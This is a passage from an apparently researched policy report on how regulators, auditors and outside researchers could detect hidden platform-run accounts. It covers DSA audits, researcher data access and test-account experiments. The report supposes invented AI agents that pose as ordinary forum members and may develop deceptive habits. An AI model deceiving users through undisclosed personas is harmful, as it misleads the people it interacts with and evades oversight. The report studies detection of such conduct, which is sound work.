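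Nothing public indicates that any of these audits looked for hidden accounts run by X, Meta or TikTok. Such accounts would most naturally come up under Articles 34 and 35, but only FTI reached a conclusion on those articles, and the criticisms Albert describes concern other systems. The Commission, rather than the auditors, took up the risks of X's own AI when it opened the Grok investigation described in eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

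Compact expects the third round of audits to include the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, which contains commitments against fake accounts and amplification by bots. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026) lists Meta and TikTok among the companies reporting under the code. An auditor could ask whether the detectors used to enforce those commitments also examine the platform's own accounts.

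### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to undergo yearly outside audits. Factories chose and paid their auditors, which created a conflict of interest, and regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the results were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a reform, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

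The two-year experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them into the reformed system and left 240 in the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory, which had to accept the choice.
- **Central payment.** A common fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Factories in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost.
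- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average remained 45,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks in the ordinary system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare both groups of auditors' reports with independent readings. Ordinary auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, small particles that pollute the air, while the colleges found that 59% did. The ordinary auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to seem implausible.

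| Measure | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution under the new rules, so better auditors joining the reformed system can't fully explain the improvement.

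Average pollution from factories in the reformed system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because of cleaner waste water. There was no clear change in air pollution. The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the improvement, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished offenders. It issued a closure warning or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading exceeded the limit by less than half.

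Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. The parts also reinforce one another. Without back-checks, for instance, a higher fee might just pay an auditor more for the same invented readings. The two-year experiment may also have been too short to show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude.

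### From factories to platforms

Gujarat's old system had seemingly strong safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off dishonest auditors. The DSA similarly forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, restricts the other services an auditor can sell to the platform and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years. But in both systems the client chooses and pays the auditor, and that arrangement failed in Gujarat.

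The pollution auditors had a great advantage because they were measuring something with a legal limit, which "systemic risk" lacks. Hidden platform-run accounts are easier to audit than systemic risk because there should be no accounts that the company's software controls and members can't identify. An audit of automated accounts could therefore be much closer to a pollution test than most DSA audits are.

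A college could check a factory's emissions by sampling its chimney, but a platform's audit is harder to repeat because the platform supplies nearly all the evidence about its accounts. A tamper-evident log would expose only changes made after that evidence was logged. A regulator could have a separate team plant harmless test networks, and auditors' pay could depend partly on how many they found, with a deduction for false alarms.

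Too few back-checks can also miss an auditor's errors. Suppose an auditor reports on 75 requirements and wrongly passes three. If a second team re-tested a random 15 of the 75, the same 20% as in Gujarat, it would have about a 49% chance of including at least one of the three. The regulator should therefore always re-test the most serious requirements and choose the remaining back-checks at random.

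Random assignment would also work less well with so few auditors. The Gujarat experiment had 42 active audit firms in its first year, while three firms did nearly all the first DSA audits. Choosing randomly among firms that follow the same advice would still produce many missing opinions. EY is also Meta's financial auditor, so it could have a valuable contract to protect even if a regulator assigned it to Meta's DSA audit. The pool would need to include specialist firms and exclude those with other substantial business from the platform.

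Paying auditors centrally looks easier than making their assignment compulsory. The European Commission already charges large platforms a yearly supervision fee, which it accounts for in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). A similar fee could pay for auditors. Compulsory assignment would probably require a change to Article 37, though the Commission can already appoint outside experts and auditors to help it monitor a platform.

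### Which remedy fits which failure

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reporting line | A product manager buries a finding | Top executives may want the accounts too |
| Whistleblower protection | The company ignores or hides a finding | Somebody inside has to know about it |
| Auditors assigned by a regulator | An auditor goes easy on a client | The company still supplies the records |
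| Inspections | The company withholds or selects records | Inspectors need to know where to look |

A separate reporting line is the cheapest remedy, and Article 41 already requires one. It should work well if the agents began deceiving people without being told to, but badly if senior executives approved the agents or came to rely on the extra activity.

Whistleblowers can go outside the company, but doing so may cost them money. Zhang turned down a $64,000 severance package because the agreement attached to it would have restricted what she could say about Facebook, according to The Verge Today. The law could cancel such terms for reports to regulators and still let companies protect genuine trade secrets. Protection also has to cover engineers who find a suspicious prompt but can't yet prove what it did, since the proof may be in records that only another team can open.

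Assigning auditors to companies, rather than letting companies choose their own, is the best-supported remedy, because the Gujarat experiment measured the effects of a package that included it. Assigned auditors should help most where the records are sound but the auditor has a reason not to look closely. An auditor hired by the company can still sometimes find what the company left out, as Ernst & Young did at Ashley Madison, although a hack had already exposed the bots.

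Whether an audit fixes anything also depends on what happens afterwards. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X for breaking the DSA's transparency rules. The Commission says the action plan that followed requires X to submit an outside audit of its changes and implement any recommendations in full. That is stricter than Article 37, which let X reject FTI's advice with an explanation. CDE Almería reports that the board of national regulators that advises the Commission still considered the plan's audit measures insufficient.

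Inspections are the strongest check on a company that controls the evidence about itself. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, European Commission inspectors can enter a platform's premises, copy records and demand explanations of its algorithms. If they announced the visit, the company could switch off the automated agents before they arrived, so they should ask for past account-creation records and stored posts as well as a list of what is running that day. A platform may have thousands of internal services, too many to examine in a few days. If an employee had told them which service was used to revive inactive groups, inspectors would know which records to copy first.

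## What can researchers obtain under the EU Digital Services Act?

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from very large online platforms. Under paragraph 12, they can ask a platform directly for data that is already public. Under paragraph 4, they can apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, which can require the platform to give them data that is not public. In principle, a vetted researcher could ask for a list of every account the platform runs itself. But by mid-September 2026 the Coordinators had approved no applications under paragraph 4, and even a successful applicant would depend on data supplied by the company under study. Both routes also cover only the largest services, so they probably wouldn't have applied to Ashley Madison, NGL or Sendit.

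### Public posts and what is missing from them

To use paragraph 12 of Article 40, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and need it to study systemic risks in the EU. They don't have to work for a university, according to *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán. Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that the platform must give researchers access "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible. The European Commission considers more than two months an undue delay, according to *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

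For Margaret, the invented gardener, this route would produce at most her posts and profile, and perhaps not even those. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe an audit of Meta's and TikTok's research tools. They ran test accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections and recorded every post that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed delivered. Then they searched for the same posts with the research tools.

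| Restriction | What the audit found | Effect on a search for the gardening agents |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of followers | This alone excluded 49.35% of the Instagram posts that the test accounts saw | Margaret's account may be too small to appear |
| Missing details | TikTok's tool supplied 32 of 186 data fields and Instagram's 100 of 236, without labels for AI content | Researchers may not be able to tell whether a post had a label |
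| Delay of up to four days | Stories and live streams never became available | Agents could post in formats that vanish within a day |
| Removed posts | Between 17.7% and 23.3% of TikTok posts became inaccessible within weeks | The posts may disappear when the company switches the agents off |
| Limit of 1,000 queries a week at Meta | Comments on a handful of viral posts could use up the whole allowance | Agents that mostly reply to others would be slow to study |

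Meta and TikTok require researchers to routinely delete collected content that the platforms later remove, according to *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026). If a platform closed its own hidden accounts, it could therefore oblige researchers to erase their copies of the evidence.

The DSA doesn't define "publicly accessible". Bekavac and Palmieri report that Meta has changed its own definition three times since launching its research tool.

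### From application to access

The detailed rules for non-public data are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025). The Commission adopted it on 1 July 2025 and published it on 9 October, and it took effect on 29 October. The procedure has six steps:

1. **Application.** The researchers apply through an online portal, either to the Coordinator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. They must prove that they belong to a research organisation, which can include a civil society group that does scientific research. They must also describe the data, explain why they need it and show how they will protect it.
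2. **First assessment.** If they apply at home, that Coordinator gives an opinion and forwards the file. The Coordinator in the platform's country makes the decision, and for most very large platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
3. **Decision.** The deciding Coordinator has 80 working days to accept or reject the application, and can take longer if it gives reasons. It may consult independent experts.
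4. **Reasoned request.** If it accepts, it sends the platform a formal request that sets out the data, the dates when access begins and ends, and how the researchers will get access. It also publishes an overview.
5. **Objections.** The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have access to the data, or that sharing it would create significant vulnerabilities in the service's security or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. If it dislikes the Coordinator's answer, it can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the Coordinator doesn't have to take part.
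6. **Access.** The platform either transfers the data or lets the researchers analyse it in a secure environment that they can't copy it from. It must also supply the documentation they need to understand it.

The time limits for the decision and for mediation add up to 145 working days, or 29 weeks. The amendment request and the Coordinator's answer take more time, as would a court case. The gardening agents would publish at least 232,000 posts while the researchers waited.

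Besides the data itself, paragraph 4 has one clear advantage over the public tools. A platform can't require vetted researchers to delete data if that might hinder their research, unless the reasoned request explicitly allows it. Under Coimisiún na Meán's guide, however, they can't share the data with peer reviewers, so other experts would have to judge a finding of hidden accounts without seeing the evidence.

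### The first applications

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, and some concerned AI features. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, by the law firm Matheson, states that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to request data. No other Coordinator had approved an application by 16 September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026), which contains notes on a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller. Therefore, no vetted researcher had received any data by that date.

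One early rejection shows how demanding the procedure is. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the request on 19 February 2026. It failed on five of seven points:

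- proof that the applicants qualified as vetted researchers
- independence from commercial interests
- security and confidentiality
- the justification for the data and the period it covered
- what the team would publish, given data protection concerns.

The applicants worked full-time at two Dutch universities, but they sent documents in a language that the Irish regulator doesn't accept. Their security plans were also insufficient, although they met the standards of earlier successful grant applications. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the beginning.

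### A request for the platform's own accounts

Suppose a university team wants to study the invented platform that runs the 200 gardening agents. The team doesn't know about the agents, so it asks about platform-run accounts in general. Its application could request the following data for a six-month period:

| Part | Data | Why the team needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Account list | Every account visible to EU members that the company's software, staff or contractors ran for the company, with a random identifier, the creation date, the template behind its instructions and whether the profile named the company | Only the company knows who operates each account |
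| Exemption status | For each account, which kinds of rule the integrity system skipped, for how long, and how many enforcement actions this blocked | To learn whether the company's safeguards cover its own accounts |
| Action records | For 100 accounts chosen at random, up to 200 records each, with the time, action, text, version of the instruction and any human approval | To compare what the accounts told members with what they had been told to do |

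The template identifier may be the most useful item on the list, because the team could use it to group the accounts without reading their instructions. On the invented platform, one group would contain all 200 agents.

The random sample of 100 accounts is small but should be large enough to include at least one gardening agent. If the platform runs 5,000 accounts, the chance of that is about 98%, and the sample would contain about four such agents on average. Four are too few to show how a network behaves, though, and researchers generally need a new application to widen a request. The team should therefore ask in its first application for ten extra accounts from any template that more than 50 accounts share.

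The researchers should also prevent the company from choosing a sample that suits it. The company could first commit to the finished list by giving the Coordinator a hash of it, and the researchers could then supply the random number used to select the accounts.

### Where the company would object

The request has to concern a systemic risk. The official list of risks in the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) includes harm to consumer protection and to civic discourse, which would cover Margaret and Tom, the invented opponent of a bill, even though a few hundred accounts in gardening groups may look too minor. Researchers don't have to prove that hidden accounts exist, because one of the purposes of Article 40 is to detect risks. They could strengthen the request by asking whether the platform's measures against fake accounts also apply to the ones it runs itself,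 since the Article allows research on such measures.

An application that accused the company of running a secret network would probably do worse. Goanta and Iamnitchi ask whether Article 40 suits forensic investigations at all, as opposed to academic research.

Necessity should be the easiest condition to meet. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells applicants to consider first whether public data would be enough, and public data can't show who operates an account. The team would need to justify the requested period separately, since the TikTok application failed partly because of its time frames. It could explain that agents may take weeks to develop a deceptive habit, and that six months should be long enough to compare their behaviour before and after a change in their instructions.

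Security is a more serious objection, since hackers could use a list of exempt accounts to choose targets. The team can reduce this risk by asking for random identifiers instead of account names and for categories of rules instead of exact detection thresholds. It could also propose to access the data in a secure environment. When a platform objects on security grounds, the Coordinator has to consider how likely and severe the harm would be, and how much the conditions of access would reduce it.

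If the platform under investigation operates the secure environment, its staff might be able to see which accounts the researchers are examining, because the operator must keep logs of who uses it. The delegated regulation allows a third party to run the environment, and the researchers should ask for that.

The company would probably object most strongly to disclosing its prompts, because they can reveal how a product works and what the company plans next. Under the European Commission's rules, commercial considerations don't automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify stricter conditions. The team might have to read the prompts on a supervised computer or accept template identifiers instead.

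The company might also claim that an instruction isn't "data". According to a summary of Annabell's *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026), the DSA never defines that word, and platforms tend to interpret it as predefined sets of aggregated, anonymous numbers. But Coimisiún na Meán says that researchers may request any type of data that meets the legal conditions, including data missing from the catalogues that platforms must publish. Bruns's notes describe these catalogues as highly superficial.

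The account list raises fewer privacy concerns for members than the action records, which could contain replies from real people. The team should complete a data protection impact assessment before applying, and should request only the text that the platform-run accounts wrote.

The hardest objection to overcome would be that the records don't exist. If the company never logged its agents' actions, or deleted the log after 30 days, the Coordinator could establish that the data was permanently unavailable but could not recover it. A company that used a contractor might say that only the contractor had the records. Researchers are therefore most likely to obtain the account list and the exemption dates, because the company needs both to operate its service.

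### The fine on X and the cases against Meta and TikTok

All the main enforcement so far concerns public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures in researchers' access. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) gives details from the decision, which a US House of Representatives committee released. X approved no applications before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of applications as of May 2024. Successful applicants could collect a million posts a month for six months, a tenth of what Twitter's former academic programme allowed. X's terms also banned scraping, the automated collection of public posts without the platform's own research tool.

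Researchers have also taken X to court. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that on 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit organisation, access to public data before Hungary's election. The access had no quota limits and lasted until 30 June. The planned research covered foreign interference and bot networks, according to *Data access under the DSA* by Hausfeld, the law firm that helped bring the case.

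In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the failures. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will give eligible researchers free access to public data, screen their applications faster and change its terms so that they no longer prohibit these researchers from scraping. X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to make these changes. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining the phrase. X could still use technical measures to block researchers who scrape.

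The cases against Meta and TikTok are less advanced. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. TikTok replied that relaxing its safeguards could conflict with EU privacy law and asked regulators to clarify how to comply with both sets of rules, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine both companies. The Commission listed only two completed actions on data access in its account of the May 2026 roundtable: the fine on X and binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress.

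It is unclear whether the part of the Meta case about researchers' access is still open. The Brussels Times reported that on 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promises on reporting and appeals binding and closed two other parts of the proceedings. The article doesn't identify those two parts, and researchers' access isn't among the continuing investigations it lists.

TikTok appears more willing than X to give researchers access. Bruns noted in March 2026 that TikTok had approved about three quarters of applications, while X had rejected about the same share. But Bekavac and Palmieri's audit included TikTok's research tool, so a high approval rate doesn't guarantee complete data.

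### When the company under study supplies the data

Researchers can work with incomplete data for a long time without noticing. Facebook gave academics in a partnership called Social Science One a large dataset about the links its users saw and shared. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published. The company acknowledged that the dataset left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not determine, and blamed a technical error. Studies based on the US data had therefore treated the more politically active half of users as representative of all of them.

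X's public advertising archive had a similar gap. Fabbri cites a study that found the archive contained only 58% of the ads shown to a sample of French users, probably because X couldn't retrieve ads from suspended or deleted accounts. Investigators of fake activity would most want to see those accounts.

A company can also focus its scam removal on the places where outsiders look. According to internal documents that Reuters described in 2025, Meta feared stricter rules in Japan, so its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people searched for most in its public ad library, ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. Meta replied that deleting an ad from the library also removes it from the platform, so fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams for users.

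In Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*, Commission representative Victor Alamercery acknowledges that researchers need to check platform data against other sources. The article suggests ad archives, transparency reports and court documents, but other comparisons would be more useful for checking a list of platform-run accounts.

The simplest check is to look for accounts that should be on the list. The company's official chatbots and help accounts are easy to identify, and an auditor could add harmless test accounts through different internal services. If the auditor created 20 test accounts and all of them appeared on the list, it would probably be missing less than 14% of the accounts created in the same ways. This would catch careless record-keeping but not a deliberate omission, because a manager could include the test accounts and leave out the 200 agents.

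Records the company keeps for other purposes are harder to falsify consistently. The team could ask how many accounts the company excludes from the user figures it gives investors. It could also compare the listed accounts' weekly posts with the posting service's count of posts by internal software. Giglietto found Facebook's error in a similar way, by comparing two sets of the company's figures.

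Researchers could also collect posts independently, identify suspicious accounts and list them in the application. The company would then have to say whether it ran each one. A false answer about a named account is riskier for the company than leaving an account off a long list, since one former employee or server record could disprove it. Most of the suspicious accounts would belong to innocent people, so the company should answer only yes or no. Researchers would need to collect the posts before applying, because they could not simply add accounts after the Coordinator had issued the request.

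## What can outsiders detect without the platform's help?

Outsiders can find accounts that act together, but they can rarely prove who runs them. Several teams have also measured how X's feed favours some posts over others. The strongest outside evidence comes from tests in which only the platform had the information needed to produce the result. For example, a Sendit user received replies to a prompt that nobody else could see.

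### Four ways of looking in

| Method | What researchers observe | Possible use against hidden accounts | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Everything the platform delivers to an account whose history they know | See who contacts a newcomer, and when | The accounts are new and artificial, and the platform may recognise them |
| Data donated by users | Feeds, files or messages that real people choose to share | Find the same message in many private inboxes | Volunteers may differ from other users |
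| Browser extensions | What a volunteer's feed contains during normal use | See which accounts keep turning up | Extensions usually miss the phone app |
| Public posts | Text, times and counts of views or likes | Build a coordination network | Private messages and deleted posts are missing |

Software can run test accounts and record more than a person would notice. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) used a tool that captures the platform's full response to the browser, including data not shown on screen. If a company carelessly sent browsers a marker like Ashley Madison's "ishost", such a tool would record it.

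Donated data could be especially useful for private messages, because schemes like Sendit's depend on each person seeing only their own inbox. If 100 Sendit users had each donated 20 of the alleged fake messages, the 2,000 messages would have been drawn from about 175 lines, so each line would have appeared about 11 times on average. If a language model varied the wording, researchers could compare the messages by meaning instead.

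Extensions can also change what people see. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes one that intercepted the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers and moved hostile political posts up or down. X had no part in the experiment. The extension ran in desktop versions of Chrome and Edge, so the volunteers had to use X only through its website.

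### What outsiders have measured on X

The studies below concern how X ranks posts, not hidden accounts, but they show how much outsiders can establish about a platform's own conduct.

On 13 July 2024 Elon Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president. Graham and Andrejevic, two Australian academics, compared engagement with Musk's posts and those of other prominent political accounts from January to October that year. They used a statistical test and found that engagement departed most sharply from its earlier average in mid-July. They then compared growth before and after that date.

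| Measure | Growth for Musk | Growth for the other accounts | Musk's extra growth relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% | 52% |
| Retweets | 238% | 152% | 34% |
| Likes | 186% | 130% | 24% |

It was reasonable to suspect that X had boosted its owner, since Musk had reportedly had about 80 engineers do so the year before. But 13 July was also the day a gunman tried to kill Trump. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* notes that the paper never mentions the attempt, although the two academics did mention it in an article for general readers. The comparison assumes that without a change at X, engagement with Musk and with the others would have grown at similar rates, which is hard to believe of a week when Musk's endorsement of Trump was itself news.

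Pixel Envy also objects that the study used only ten accounts and compared Democratic politicians with right-wing commentators. *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) reports weaker evidence of a boost for Republican accounts in general than for Musk. Some posts may also be missing because X had restricted researchers' access. The study therefore documents an unusual jump but is weak evidence that X caused it.

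Test accounts give researchers more control. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 of them on X for six weeks around the 2024 US election and collected 9.79 million posts. Thirty followed nobody, to show what X recommends to new users. Among the 20 accounts that X recommended most to these thirty, right-leaning ones received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. The test accounts never clicked on anything, which made them easy to compare but unlike real users.

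In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) made their accounts more lifelike by having a language model decide whether each one should like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on election day. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithmic feed contained 39% more toxic posts and 23% more right-leaning ones, relative to their usual share. It had no significant effect on left-leaning posts.

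Morosini and colleagues' design is more useful here than those figures. They wrote 14 personas and gave each one 80 accounts. All 80 followed the same instructions, but some displayed a different age, gender or location, so any systematic difference in what X showed them had to come from that detail. The average effects were close to zero. Within individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as chance alone would produce. They call this part of the study exploratory.

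Real users' feeds showed a similar tilt. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Hundreds of them used an extension to save the first 100 posts in each feed, then uploaded the file. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed. People who switched to it from the chronological feed also became more conservative on several issues, while switching the other way had no comparable effect.

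Three teams using different methods thus found that X's feed favoured right-leaning posts, so the tilt is fairly well established for the periods they studied. Its cause is much less clear. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X promotes posts that conflict with users' stated values. One likely reason, according to NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs*, is that people often reply to posts they dislike and the algorithm treats replies as interest. Counting replies this way could produce some of the tilt without anyone at X ordering it. However, the test accounts that Ye and colleagues ran never replied to anything, so the accounts' own replies can't explain the tilt in their feeds.

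X has published much of its recommendation code, but outsiders can't learn everything the system does by reading it. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced decisions back from the user's timeline through about 615,000 lines of code. They found 13 places where the code depends on a model, list, service or setting that X left out, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it published.

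### Who runs the cluster?

It is even harder to determine who runs hidden accounts. Suppose a researcher notices that ten members of the invented gardening groups often post in the same threads and have suspiciously similar household problems. A coordination network could confirm that the ten behave alike, but they could be run by the platform, a marketing contractor or a scammer preparing to ask for money. The posts might be identical in all three cases, so the researcher could distinguish them only with the company's records.

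Some observations would still make the platform a more likely explanation.

| Observation | Why it points to the platform | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't block the accounts | Outsiders can't normally switch off blocking | It may be a bug, as Meta said of its labelled characters, and a careful company would let users block its hidden accounts |
| The accounts survive mass removals | The integrity system may have instructions to skip them | Outsiders can have exemptions too, like the US military's accounts on Twitter, or may simply be good at hiding |
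| They contact new test accounts within hours | The platform is the first to know that an account exists | Strangers also look for newcomers |
| Their activity changes when the company releases a product | The same staff or software may control both | Outsiders adapt to new products too |

An account's survival is stronger evidence that the platform runs it if the platform removes most other fakes. In the NATO centre's 2025 test, X removed 82% of the fake accounts within five weeks, while TikTok removed 4%. If a platform's own accounts always survived, survival on X would multiply the odds that the platform ran a cluster by about 5.6 (1 / 0.18). On TikTok it would barely change the odds. Even on X, if the company ran one in every 1,000 suspicious clusters, survival would raise the probability only from 0.1% to about 0.6%. Accounts run by careful outside operators also survive more often than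 the cheap accounts in that test, which weakens the evidence further.

Unsolicited messages to new accounts are weak evidence that a platform's own systems are responsible, unless researchers control how strangers could have found the accounts. In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, two accounts posing as 13-year-olds on X received unsolicited messages from adults after the testers changed a default privacy setting, according to Hindustan Times' *Study finds Elon Musk's X exposing young teens to pornographic content*. Nothing suggests that X sent the messages, and the accounts had also been able to join communities where strangers could have noticed them.

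Product releases are so frequent that one will often fall near a change in the accounts' activity by chance. If a company announces a change every two weeks and researchers accept a match within three days on either side, half of all dates will match. The real date of a change may also be unknown. Musk once announced two changes to X's recommendations without establishing whether all users already had them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*. Researchers should at least write down which releases they expect to matter before they look at the accounts' activity.

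Several clues are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. An outsider with an exemption would survive removals and might also be able to contact hundreds of newcomers without being stopped, so the exemption could be an innocent explanation for both clues.

### An experiment with control accounts

A better test would use information that only the platform has. Anyone can see that a member has stopped posting, but normally only the platform knows when a member who never posted has stopped opening the app. The platform also has a commercial reason to win that person back. If friendly strangers wrote mostly to such members just after they stopped opening the app, the platform would become a much stronger suspect.

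Researchers could test this with 800 accounts, fewer than Morosini and colleagues used:

1. They create the accounts over several weeks, with names, pictures and interests assigned at random. None of the accounts ever posts, likes or follows anything, and all of them hide when they were last online.
2. For two weeks, each account reads its feed for 20 minutes a day.
3. A random half then stop opening the app, while the others continue as before. To a stranger, the two halves look the same.
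4. Within each half, a random 200 accounts are visible in search and friend suggestions, and the other 200 use privacy settings that hide them from both.
5. After four more weeks, the researchers count how many accounts in each group received a message or follow from someone who appeared to be an ordinary member. They ignore the platform's own openly labelled reminders.

Researchers can't log in to the lapsed accounts to check messages without making those accounts active again. They should therefore have every account's notifications sent to an email inbox they control, and log in to all 800 accounts on the last day. Whoever classifies the messages should not know which group an account belonged to.

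The hidden accounts are necessary because a platform can influence who gets messages without writing any itself. It might suggest lapsed members to real people so that a friendly message might bring those members back.

| Explanation | Accounts that strangers can find | Hidden accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers write to whomever they come across | Lapsed and active accounts receive similar amounts | Almost no contact |
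| The platform suggests lapsed members to real people | Lapsed accounts receive more | Almost no contact |
| Platform-run accounts write to lapsed members | Lapsed accounts receive more | Lapsed accounts receive more |

Suppose 16 of the 200 hidden lapsed accounts receive a message, compared with 2 of the 200 hidden active ones. The difference is 7 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 3 to 11. Morosini and colleagues had only 20 accounts for each combination of persona and displayed detail. With groups that small, the same rates would mean about two contacts in one group and none in the other, which could easily be luck.

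Before accusing the company, the researchers would have to rule out other explanations. The privacy setting might not work, so they should search for the hidden accounts from elsewhere. One spammer might have written to all 16, so they should count senders as well as messages. A contractor or thief with access to login data could also produce the same result, though a contractor would probably have got the data from the company. Even then, the researchers would not know from the result whether someone had ordered the messages or an agent with a broad mandate had discovered that they worked.

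Finding no difference would not clear the platform either, because the gardening agents write in groups and might never send a private message. To detect them, researchers could create closed groups that no stranger can find, let half of the groups go quiet, and see whether anyone joins without an invitation. This test would also miss the agents if the platform kept them out of closed groups.

### Legal and technical barriers

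A research team with 800 test accounts fits the platforms' own definitions of a coordinated network that hides its operator. Morosini and colleagues added human-like delays, staggered the creation of their accounts and gave each one an internet address that matched its supposed location. X still locked some accounts until the team's software could verify their email addresses. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used 100 rented residential internet addresses to make its accounts look American.

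A platform may distort the experiment by removing test accounts. Active accounts give an integrity system more behaviour to examine, so the platform might remove more of them than of the lapsed accounts. Morosini and colleagues found no such imbalance between their groups, but they varied only what the accounts displayed. A platform that recognised the test accounts could also tell its own agents to avoid them.

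Platforms generally ban fake accounts in their terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a US district court ruled that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the main federal computer-crime law. Morosini and colleagues relied on that case and worked with a law clinic. The ruling doesn't stop a platform from closing the accounts or suing for breach of contract, and it doesn't apply outside the United States.

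Public posts have become harder to collect too. Researchers once studied Twitter more than other platforms because its official data service supported such work, but that access has ended, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025). Donated feeds avoid some of these problems because the volunteers are real members. But donated inboxes also contain messages from people who never agreed to take part. Software on the volunteer's device could reduce this intrusion by uploading only messages from strangers, or only a numerical summary of each message's meaning, which is enough to find the same message in many inboxes.
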